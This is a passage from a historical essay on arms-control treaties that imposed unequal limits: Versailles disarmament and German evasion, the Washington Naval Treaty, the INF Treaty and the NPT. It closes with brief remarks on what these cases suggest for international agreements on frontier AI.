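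The Allies disagreed about the cause of the delays. French leaders blamed bad faith and wanted to occupy more territory. Lloyd George thought a weak German government was doing what it could amid riots and attempted coups, and he preferred to negotiate. But in May 1921, with Germany also behind on reparations, he agreed to threaten an occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. By that autumn Germany had met most of the terms, including the army limit of 100,000 men. By the spring of 1922 it had destroyed nearly six million rifles and carbines.

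This was what Schelling later called compellence, with a fairly definite demand and a penalty Germany could avoid by complying. Carrying out the threat worked less well. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, over reparations, the Germans stopped cooperating and inspections lapsed for nearly two years.

Meanwhile the German army was preparing to evade the treaty. Under General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded it from 1920 to 1926, it trained the soldiers the treaty allowed it as the core of a larger force. It also worked with the Soviet Union, where inspectors could not go, testing tanks at Kazan and poison gas near Saratov and training pilots at Lipetsk. The army hid some of this work from its own government.

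Germany also found legal ways around the treaty. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander, had suggested controlling German military spending, but the final terms did not include this, and Germany funded weapons research. With its "pocket battleships", Germany exploited a clause that capped a ship's tonnage but not the size of its guns. The treaty was much more effective at removing existing weapons than at stopping Germany from learning how to build new ones.

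Tanner argues that historians have exaggerated Seeckt's cadre force, since even with all its illegally trained men Germany could not have matched France's active army, and it lacked heavy weapons. He considers the research and testing more serious.

After the Ruhr crisis the Allies carried out a general inspection and found Germany complying with about 95 percent of the terms. They delayed withdrawing troops from the northern Rhineland because of the remaining violations, but their attitude softened after the Locarno agreements of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders. Germany joined the League in 1926. That December the *Manchester Guardian* revealed Germany's secret work in the Soviet Union, and the Allies did nothing. They withdrew the last inspectors on 31 January 1927.

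Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. TIME's report that week, *Momentous Transition*, called this untrue and said the Allies had settled for a "practical minimum". The League could still order investigations by majority vote, but it never did.

### The promise comes due

In their June 1919 reply to the German delegation, the Allies promised immediate talks on disarmament. The League set up a preparatory commission in 1925, which finished a draft convention in December 1930. The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932, nearly thirteen years after the Allies' promise.

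France had reasons for the delay beyond bad faith. In 1919 it had given up its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany in return for British and American promises to defend France. The US Senate never ratified the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it. Like Germany, France was waiting on an unkept promise. It also had twenty million fewer people than Germany, and its governments insisted on security before disarmament.

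At Geneva, Germany asked for equality, which could mean either that the others disarmed to its level or that it rearmed to theirs. It left the conference in the summer of 1932. To bring it back, Britain, France, Italy and the United States joined Germany on 11 December in a declaration that the conference should be guided by the principle of "equality of rights" for the disarmed states, within a system that gave security to all. For the first time, the main victors had accepted that the unequal limits set at Versailles should end. But the declaration contained no numbers or timetable, and France could still argue that security had to come first.

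Adolf Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. In March 1933 Britain proposed armies of 200,000 men each for Germany, France, Italy and Poland, not counting French troops overseas. By October the British, French and Americans had revised the plan into two stages. In the first, lasting about four years, Germany would convert its army to short service under international supervision. The heavily armed powers would begin real reductions only in the second, so Germany would again have to wait. On 14 October 1933, the day the British foreign secretary presented the revised plan, Germany announced that it was leaving both the conference and the League.

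Hitler might well have left the talks whatever the terms. He was already rearming, and a plan with working inspectors would have hindered him. The revised plan gave him a respectable grievance to cite when he left.

### Open rearmament and the naval agreement of 1935

On 9 March 1935 Germany announced that it would no longer observe the air clauses. A week later it brought back conscription and said it would more than triple its army. Britain, France and Italy protested jointly.

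Three months later, Britain made a separate deal. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935 allowed Germany a fleet of 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage, a figure Germany had proposed. Germany could also build submarines, which Versailles had banned, up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, and more after notice and discussion with London. The main naval powers had already accepted fixed ratios among themselves in 1922 and 1930.

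According to the State Department's annotated text of the treaty, *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the agreement cancelled the naval clauses between Britain and Germany but left them technically in force for the treaty's other parties. Britain had legalised part of what Germany was already doing without getting anything for France, which had relied on the same clauses.

There was a case for the naval agreement, since Germany was already building warships beyond the Versailles limits and a ceiling it had agreed to might last longer than one it had been forced to sign. But the ceiling was so far above the size of the existing German fleet that Germany could build for years before reaching it. Hitler denounced the agreement on 28 April 1939, less than four years after it was signed.

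### How long the terms held, and why

Officially, the army limit lasted from 1921 until March 1935. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later. Inspections can only partly explain why the terms lasted that long, because the inspectors left in 1927, eight years before Germany openly repudiated the terms.

Germany's weakness explains more of its compliance. France had a far stronger army, and Allied troops stayed in part of the Rhineland until 1930. Germany also gained from mostly complying under Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929. It got a partial evacuation of the Rhineland, a League seat and the end of inspections, though not the general disarmament it had been promised, which would have been a larger gain.

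### Broken promise or failed enforcement?

Tanner blames the collapse mainly on the failure to achieve general disarmament. The victors made some cuts. Britain ended conscription, and France had reduced its term of service to one year by 1928. But they never adopted the general scheme they had discussed in 1919, and nothing they did made Germany their equal.

If the broken promise caused German rearmament, Germany's evasion of the treaty should have begun, or at least grown sharply, once it was clear that the other powers would not disarm. But Seeckt was already planning around the treaty in 1920, when the victors had barely had time to break their promise. A credible offer of equality should also have slowed rearmament, and Hitler's response in 1933 suggests that it did not. That is weak evidence, though, because the offer came late and Hitler was unusually unlikely to be swayed by it.

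A fairer test would have been an offer with a fixed date, made to one of the democratic governments before Hitler. The closest to this came in April 1932, when Chancellor Heinrich Brüning put fairly modest demands to British and American leaders near Geneva. They seemed receptive, but the French premier was absent, and nothing was settled before Brüning fell from office at the end of May. It's hard to know whether a deal would have saved his government, which also faced six million unemployed.

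The enforcement explanation predicts that Germany would comply when it expected punishment and stop when it didn't. The ultimatum of 1921 fits this well, and so does what Hitler told a group of generals in February 1933. According to notes taken by one of them, he said that the military build-up would be the most dangerous time, because France would attack before it was finished if it had real statesmen. He evidently meant to rearm regardless of what others did with their weapons, and worried mainly about being stopped. The explanation would be stronger if German records showed that he would have backed down in 1935 or 1936, and weaker if they showed that he would have fought.

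The two explanations also overlap, because the broken promise made enforcement harder. Burns and Urquidi doubt that the victors' failure to disarm legally released Germany from its obligations, but they think it gave the Germans a strong moral argument, which did much to prepare people in Britain and America for the day Germany renounced the terms. To measure that effect, a historian would look for British ministers privately citing the unkept promise, rather than the cost of a war or the state of the armed forces, as a reason not to act.

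Even that is only a partial explanation, because Lloyd George was already arguing against occupying the Ruhr in April 1920, before anyone could complain of a broken promise. On this evidence, the victors' failure to disarm does little to explain why Hitler rearmed, though it probably does more to explain why so few people in Britain wanted to stop him.

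## Unequal limits that bound the leader too: the Washington Naval Treaty and the INF Treaty

In 1921 the United States was building more battleships than any other country and could expect to have the world's strongest fleet within a few years. It offered to scrap most of the ships it was building if Britain and Japan would stop too. The treaty that followed limited Japan to three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage. Japan signed it, although unlike Germany at Versailles, it was free to refuse.

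In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The limits were unequal, as they were under the Washington Naval Treaty, but in both cases neither side went on building the restricted weapons.

### Hughes's offer

*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes the competing naval plans. Japan was pursuing an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, the United States wanted a "Navy Second to None", and Britain was planning larger ships of its own.

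Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by presenting a list of ships to scrap, starting with American ones. He argued that one building programme always led to another, so the powers could not regulate the race and would have to end it (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes, 1921). He proposed that nobody build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for at least ten years. He also said it would be wrong to ask any single naval power to give up its ships while the others kept theirs.

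The Spectator (1921) reported a week later that the United States would scrap fifteen new ships, which would have totaled 618,000 tons when finished, and fifteen old ones totaling 227,740 tons. The country had already spent more than $330 million on the new ships. The table compares the offer with the limits in the final treaty, whose text San Diego State University reproduces. The fourth column adds up what each navy would have scrapped and kept.

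| | Ships to scrap or abandon | Tons given up | Share of tonnage built or under way | Tons kept under the offer | Final treaty limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 63% | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 23 | 583,375 | 49% | 604,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 60% | 299,700 | 315,000 |

Japan would also have dropped eight planned ships it had not started work on. The treaty allowed France and Italy, whose navies had declined during the war, 175,000 tons each.

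On these figures, Japan had about 56 percent of the American tonnage before the offer, counting unfinished ships, and would have had 60 percent after it, so the American cut would have narrowed the gap slightly. If Japan had carried out its part while the United States finished its fifteen new ships and scrapped only its old ones, Japan would have had about 27 percent.

Hughes wanted each navy reduced to its listed ships within three months of an agreement, and he did not ask Japan to go first. The final treaty allowed six months to disable ships and eighteen to scrap them, and these deadlines applied to all three navies.

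The Washington treaty had no inspectors to enforce it. Each power had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship, how large the ship would be, when it was finished and when the old one was gone. These notices were mostly enough for battleships, which took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch. They were less reliable for a ship's exact weight, and Italy later built cruisers well over the permitted size.

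Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft. He thought one would be impracticable because builders could so easily adapt commercial planes. He also proposed limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but Britain and France would not accept his figures. For cruisers, the treaty capped only the size and guns of each ship, and the navies began competing in cruisers instead.

### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

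Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. Its naval planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times. By that rule, Japan could expect to win at 70 percent but not at 60.

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, led the delegation and was more worried about having no treaty. On 1 December he cabled Tokyo that if the conference failed, the resulting building race would push Japan below the 60 percent it was resisting. Robert Markle's 1985 thesis, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, follows the negotiations through these cables. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Kato also recognised that mutual limits would shrink the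 American fleet, which most threatened Japan.

Cost supported the same conclusion, since naval construction was taking up as much as a third of Japan's national budget. Kato's chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji (no relation), drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial strength. He thought Japan needed the highest possible ratio before a war because the United States could always outbuild it once one began.

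Kato Tomosaburo may have overestimated the naval race he was trying to avoid. Before the conference, Senators Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood had told Elihu Root, another American delegate, that there was no chance Congress would pay for the navy's plans. Hughes's offer appealed to Japan partly because a race looked so expensive, and Tokyo could not be sure that Congress would refuse to fund the American side of it.

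### The Pacific bases

Japan also received compensation. On 1 December Kato told Arthur Balfour, the British delegate, that the Japanese public felt menaced by rumours of heavy American spending in Guam and the Philippines, and that he could not easily separate the ratio from this issue. Within two weeks the three powers had agreed in principle to leave their Pacific bases as they were.

This became Article XIX of the treaty. The article covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, but not Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore or the main Japanese islands.

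The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes accepted the trade because he believed, correctly, that Congress would not fund major bases in the western Pacific in peacetime. The American promise not to build them was very valuable to Japan, because without forward bases an American fleet would arrive far from its repair docks and fuel. The article concludes that Japan came away dominant in the region. The US Navy's General Board had wanted both the bases and a fleet twice Japan's size, and got neither.

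Each concession depended on the other. In January 1922 the delegates quarrelled over whether the Bonin Islands and Amami-Oshima counted as part of Japan proper, which would have exempted them from the bases clause. Kato warned Tokyo that the clause had been a condition of accepting the ratio, so if it failed, the ratio would in theory fail too. He thought that would leave Japan much worse off and recommended giving way on the islands. Hughes could not easily take back the promise about bases either, because Japan could then have withdrawn its consent to 60 percent.

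### What Hughes knew from Japanese cables

American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's instructions during the talks. On 2 December, Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau, known as the Black Chamber, decoded a cable that Tokyo had sent four days earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Tokyo had authorized its delegates to accept a 5:5:3 ratio if pressed, so Hughes only had to keep pressing.

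Markle's summary of the same cable makes the story less simple. Tokyo listed four positions in order of preference:

1. A ratio of 10:7.
2. A ratio of 10:6.5.
3. A ratio of 10:6, with Japan keeping its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers reducing or freezing their Pacific defences.
4. Hughes's original 10:6 with nothing in return, which the delegates should avoid if possible.

Japan got the third and kept the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted scrapped as unfinished and which Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for. In exchange, the United States completed two more battleships and scrapped two older ones, and Britain built two new ships and scrapped four. Mainly because of these changes, the final limits were slightly higher than those Hughes had offered. Hughes made concessions to get the ratio even though he had Tokyo's instructions in front of him.

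Markle argues that the cables mostly confirmed a plan Hughes had already made. Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, was reporting much the same from ordinary conversations. By 23 November he saw no reason for great concessions to Kato, because the Japanese government wanted an agreement so badly. Hughes held to 60 percent both before and after the cable. To show that codebreaking changed the result, a historian would need evidence that Hughes had been ready to accept 65. The cables probably made it easier for him to refuse, since he could see that refusal was unlikely to break up the conference.

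Yardley lost his job when the bureau closed in 1929, and in 1931 he published a book describing how it had read the Japanese messages. The disclosure was embarrassing, and opponents of the treaty in Japan could now say that the other side had been reading their delegates' messages during the negotiations.

### Why Japan left

The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923. Kato Tomosaburo, by then prime minister and the man in the navy best able to defend the treaty, died a week later. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff. The Navy Ministry, which had to find the money for ships, generally supported limits.

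The two groups clashed over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and limited the smaller warships that the Washington treaty had left uncapped. Japan got close to 70 percent in those ships overall, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. According to a telegram published by the State Department, Kato Kanji, now chief of the General Staff, objected to the cruiser ratio and to a halt in submarine building. The government signed anyway. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, and Hamaguchi died the next year.

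In September 1931 Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria, and in 1933 Japan left the League of Nations after the League condemned the occupation. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London Naval Treaty and the seizure of Manchuria, and tried to regain it from mid-1933 by speaking in its own voice. Navy leaders forced out many officers who had supported the treaties. An American report, also published by the State Department, described younger officers, backed by Kato Kanji and other admirals, who wanted either parity or freedom from all limits.

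American policy was changing as well. For most of the 1920s the United States had built fewer cruisers and destroyers than it could have, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American one than the agreed ratios implied. In March 1934 Congress authorised building the navy up to its treaty limits. As the new ships were built, Japan's relative strength would fall towards the agreed ratios.

At talks in London later that year, Japan asked for a common upper limit for all the major navies. The United States refused to change the ratios. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty (EBSCO, *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*). The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits lasted until the end of 1936. Japanese delegates walked out of a last conference in January 1936. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that American and British leaders were not alarmed, because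 they were convinced they would win a race. In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty maximum had been 35,000 tons.

The industrial gap that had persuaded Kato Tomosaburo in 1921 remained in 1934, so his argument for accepting 60 percent still applied. But the men now deciding wanted a free hand in China, where the United States was the likeliest opponent, and they were more willing to risk losing a race. They also cared about status. The ratio put Japan's inferiority in writing, and Japanese naval officers could point to it whenever the treaty came up for renewal.

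The Washington Naval Treaty lasted thirteen years, which is still fairly long for an unequal limit. Japan gave formal notice when it left, whereas Germany had spent much of the same period evading the Treaty of Versailles. Japan's notice gave the other navies two years to prepare, and the US Navy began designing new battleships before the limits expired.

### The INF Treaty of 1987

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, a class in which the Soviet Union was well ahead. From 1976 it deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe but not the United States. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to put 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer negotiations in the meantime.

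In November 1981, President Ronald Reagan opened with the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and older intermediate-range missiles. This was close to a one-sided halt, since the Soviet Union would destroy missiles already in service while the United States would give up a plan. Moscow refused, and its negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive.

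Talks resumed in 1985, and Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. By then the United States had missiles of its own to scrap. It destroyed 846, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, including 654 SS-20s, leaving neither country with any of the missiles the treaty banned. Both could keep the missiles' nuclear warheads and guidance systems.

Supporters of the 1983 deployment credit it with forcing the Soviet Union to accept terms it had refused in 1981. The deployment did give the Soviets something to gain from a treaty, since the Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But for two years after the missiles arrived, Moscow still did not accept those terms. Its position changed after Gorbachev took power. He wanted lower tension and relief for a weak economy, and he dropped two earlier conditions, that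 the deal count British and French missiles and that Reagan limit his missile-defence programme. The deployment may have been necessary for the treaty, but it doesn't seem to have been enough.

### Timetable and inspections

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side had eighteen months to destroy its shorter-range missiles, which had ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Each had to eliminate its longer-range missiles in two phases, cutting to missiles that carried no more than 200 warheads within 29 months and to zero within three years.

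Because the Soviet Union started with far more warheads, the common ceiling forced it to make most of its extra cuts in the first phase. The two sides then gave up the rest from roughly equal positions. Neither had to disarm completely while trusting the other to follow, and each could stop if the other fell behind. This is about as close as any of these agreements came to eliminating the interim period.

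Inspectors first visited the declared sites to count each side's missiles, and then watched the missiles being destroyed. After that, each side could make short-notice visits to listed sites, up to twenty a year for three years, fifteen a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Each government also kept resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk was important because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Forty years earlier, Soviet diplomats had refused to let inspectors live in their country, but this time American sites were open on the same terms.

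A ban was also easier to check than a ratio would have been. Finding a single missile proves a breach of a ban, but to prove a breach of a numerical limit, inspectors have to find and count all the missiles the other side has.

Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, which had inherited the Soviet obligations, of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile flew far enough to break the treaty and accused the United States of also breaching it, including with missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. Continued inspections might not have settled the dispute, since they covered only listed sites and a new missile could be developed elsewhere.

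The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, which ended on 2 August. Russia's missile was the official reason, but China was also a factor. China had never joined the treaty, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate it if China were a member. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended.

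### How much the larger cuts cost

In both treaties, the side with more ships or missiles gave up more of them. The United States agreed to scrap nearly twice Japan's tonnage, and the Soviet Union destroyed a thousand more missiles than the United States. Neither treaty let one side keep building what the other had renounced.

The larger cuts were less of a sacrifice than their size suggests, though. Congress might never have paid to finish and man all the new American battleships, and the treaty ended an expensive naval race that the United States wanted to stop. The Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads that could hit the same European targets as the SS-20s, and in return for its cuts it got rid of American missiles, including the Pershings, that threatened its territory. Both countries could do without the weapons they gave up, and it is harder to say what either would have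 done if those weapons had been the main source of its power.

That makes this kind of deal hard to apply to frontier AI. An American government that expects AI to decide its economic and military position will not see its lead as something it can spare, like a surplus battleship. It might still find something to trade like the Pacific bases, a plan that is unlikely to get funding at home but worries China enough that it would make concessions to stop it.

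## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: five states keep nuclear weapons and the rest renounce them

The Washington Naval Treaty and the INF Treaty limited every country that signed them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments began signing on 1 July 1968, prohibits nuclear weapons only for countries that did not already have them. It has lasted longer than any arrangement described so far. Nearly every country has joined, for a total of 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

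The treaty is the best evidence that countries will accept a lasting division of this kind, but most of those that accepted it were not competing with the states that proposed it.

### What each article requires

Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this condition, China by a little over two years. France and China had this status without signing the treaty, and both stayed out until 1992. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its bombs, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991.

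Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear states make them. It doesn't limit how many they build for themselves. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons.

Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear states have no such duty, and the treaty gives the other members no way to inspect American or Soviet weapons factories.

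In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Much of this technology can also serve a weapons programme. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of declassified documents, American officials warned at the time that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while a member, then leave and quickly build a bomb. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

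Article VI contains the nuclear states' side of the bargain, although it binds every member. It commits them to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament.

The treaty was also limited in time. Article X called for a conference after 25 years, in 1995, at which a majority of members would decide whether to make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. Amending the treaty was much harder, because Article VIII requires every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to vote in favor.

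### The American and Soviet bargain over West Germany

By the early 1960s both superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They disagreed mostly about West Germany. Washington was promoting a Multilateral Force (MLF), a NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several countries. It was partly meant to give the West Germans a share in nuclear defence without a bomb of their own. Moscow thought it would be the first step towards a West German bomb.

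Drawing on diplomatic records, William Alberque (2017) reports in a study for the French institute Ifri that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his allies in October 1963 that he could accept NATO's nuclear sharing if a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader Władysław Gomułka objected strongly and wanted an explicit ban on multilateral forces. The Soviet position hardened after Khrushchev fell in 1964. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet reply to Baruch in 1946, told the Americans that Moscow would regard the Multilateral Force (MLF) as a hostile act.

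In September 1965 the Soviets proposed a draft treaty that would have barred non-nuclear states from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, an official on the US National Security Council, worried that this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements, under which American bombs were stationed in allied countries. But he also thought the Soviets might stop objecting to these arrangements if the Americans dropped the proposed Multilateral Force (MLF).

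The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about verification. When a Soviet diplomat suggested that each side's intelligence agencies could do the checking, Secretary of State Dean Rusk acknowledged that he was asking Moscow for a unilateral concession. He said the Soviets already got 97 percent of what they wanted to know from American openness, another 2 percent from officials who talked too much, and the rest from espionage. The treaty settled their dispute by exempting both governments from inspection.

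President Lyndon Johnson gradually moved from sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies to involving them in nuclear planning. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set up a NATO committee in which allies, including West Germany, could discuss nuclear targets and strategy. In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard conceded to Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" any longer, but said Germans needed to know what voice they would have in strategy.

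That same month Rusk proposed to Gromyko that they write the first two articles together. He said that if the superpowers agreed, they could not force other countries to sign but would be much better placed to influence them. By December they had a text. Its ban on transferring weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" ended the MLF. The text didn't mention consultation, or American bombs in Europe that stayed in American hands. Washington told its allies that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, and that it would no longer apply if war came and the United States decided to release the bombs. The Soviets knew of this reading and chose not to contest it.

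Each superpower thus got the other's agreement by making a real concession, though neither gave up any of its own weapons. The Americans gave up a NATO project that some of their own officials had pushed for years, and the Soviets accepted American bombs on West German soil.

### What the countries without bombs asked for

The non-nuclear states had already set out their own terms. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly put aside competing American and Soviet resolutions and adopted resolution 2028 by 93 votes to 0, with five abstentions. The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee had drafted it. Its five principles were that the treaty should have no loopholes, embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards disarmament, include workable provisions to make it effective, and respect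 the right to create regional nuclear-free zones.

The drafters had an awkward negotiating position because most of the countries they spoke for were already forgoing nuclear weapons without a treaty, and so had less to offer in exchange. According to the United Nations summary record, the delegate from Cyprus suggested in committee that the resolution should welcome the restraint that non-nuclear states were showing while they waited.

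The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 had no disarmament article. In September Mexico proposed one saying that the nuclear states should negotiate agreements to end all tests, stop making nuclear weapons, and destroy stockpiles and delivery systems. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the pressure for such an article to a fear among non-nuclear states of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The American and Soviet negotiators supported the Mexican idea to win votes for the treaty. They kept the obligation to negotiate in Article VI but moved most of the specific items to the preamble, as hopes.

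Countries that renounced the bomb also wanted to know who would help them if someone threatened them with it. In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a clause in which nuclear states would promise not to use the weapons against members that had none on their territory. The United States refused, because the promise would have covered Poland but not West Germany, where American bombs were stationed. The final treaty contained no security guarantee.

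Instead, on 19 June 1968, the Security Council adopted resolution 255, with five of its fifteen members, including India and Pakistan, abstaining. The resolution welcomed the intention of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to seek immediate Council action to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. Any of the three could still veto help for a victim it disliked. The resolution did not commit any country to fight, and a state that already had a protector gained almost nothing from it.

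### What West Germany, Italy and Japan got before they ratified

The countries most able to build a bomb were slow to ratify the treaty. West Germany and Italy signed in 1969 and Japan in 1970, but none of them ratified it until the mid-1970s.

West Germany had never been enthusiastic about the treaty. According to an American paper in the National Security Archive, the Germans saw little benefit in it, since they had renounced making nuclear weapons on their own soil in 1954, and they resented the US decision to approach the Soviet Union first. They also expected tremendous pressure to sign. In the Wilson Center's summary of a December 1966 conversation, the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, complained that the draft would close off "all of the available options for participation in nuclear defense".

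West Germany could not stop the treaty, so it tried to make the terms less burdensome. *Bonn und die Bombe* (Kuentzel 2014) organizes its account of this effort around the treaty's limited term, the right to withdraw, lighter inspections and support for nuclear energy. West Germany gained something on each. Inspectors would concentrate on the flow of nuclear material past "certain strategic points" instead of having free access to plants. A clause let countries negotiate safeguards together, so Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, could keep doing much of the inspecting while the IAEA checked its work. Washington and London offered to open their civilian plants to the IAEA, so that German industry would not be the only one with foreign inspectors. West Germany also had a seat on NATO's nuclear planning group.

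Italy shared most of these gains. Its government was unhappy about its second-class status, and in 1965 Foreign Minister Amintore Fanfani had proposed instead that non-nuclear countries renounce the bomb only for a limited period and be free to reconsider if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament. The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty had no end date. Italy pressed for a limited term, and the compromise was 25 years. Italy, West Germany and their non-nuclear Euratom partners ratified together on 2 May 1975, three days before the first conference to review the treaty.

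Japan waited another year. Its negotiators wanted inspection terms no worse than Euratom's, and had secured them in outline by early 1975. Its conservatives wanted to know that American protection would last. In August 1975 President Gerald Ford and Prime Minister Takeo Miki jointly announced that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear as well as conventional attack. The Diet approved the treaty the following year.

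These countries held out until they had received most of their compensation or had it in writing, and they gave up the option to build nuclear weapons, since they had none. They also kept an alliance whose value did not depend on the treaty. If the United States broke its promise on disarmament, Japan would still have the American forces based there.

### Why India refused

India had supported the idea of a treaty and was one of the eight sponsors of resolution 2028, but by 1968 it had decided that the text did not meet the resolution's requirement of balance. Indian negotiators argued that proliferation included the growth of existing arsenals, and that a treaty which stopped only the countries without nuclear weapons would not address the main danger. They also objected to Article V, under which only nuclear states could carry out "peaceful" explosions, for instance to dig canals.

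India also had security reasons to refuse the treaty. American documents describe it as having "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. The treaty allowed China to keep nuclear weapons but would have barred India from acquiring them. India had no ally to protect it from a nuclear-armed China, and it had sought a guarantee from the nuclear powers but found none it trusted. Resolution 255 would have been a poor substitute even before 1971, when the government in Beijing took over China's Security Council seat and gained a veto over any Council help for India.

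India's position comes closest to that of a country asked to stop while a rival that is already ahead may continue, and India refused to sign the treaty. It had much less leverage over the nuclear powers than West Germany did, but it also had much less to lose by refusing.

### What the nuclear states did after 1968

By standard estimates, the world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986, and has roughly 12,000 today. The counts vary by several thousand depending on whether they include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

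The Soviet Union accounted for most of the growth in warheads. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and was already shrinking when the treaty opened for signature, although the United States later put several warheads on each missile and made its missiles more accurate. The Soviet stockpile grew from under 10,000 to 40,000 or more. A country that ratified in 1970 in the hope of early disarmament would have seen the total rise for sixteen years.

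The combined American and Soviet nuclear stockpile, now held by the United States and Russia, has fallen by more than four-fifths from its Cold War peak. American officials have often cited this as proof that the United States kept its commitments under Article VI. The timing suggests other causes. The INF Treaty, the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons and the two countries' withdrawal of short-range weapons that year all came as the Cold War was ending, and neither government seems to have needed persuasion from the non-nuclear states. The cuts reversed an arms race, which was one of the aims of Article VI, but they left the two largest arsenals far short of disarmament.

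### The dispute over Article VI

Governments disagree about what Article VI requires. The nuclear states have tended to treat it as a duty to negotiate that leaves the timing to them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice read it more strictly, holding unanimously in a non-binding advisory opinion that states must bring negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion.

The non-nuclear members had their best chance to press the nuclear states in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries wanted to extend the treaty in fixed periods so that they could keep reviewing the bargain. The United States campaigned hard to make it permanent, and on 11 May the conference agreed without a vote. In return, the nuclear states accepted a stronger review process and principles calling for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks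 on ending production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive" cuts to nuclear arsenals. A separate resolution, which helped secure Arab consent, called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

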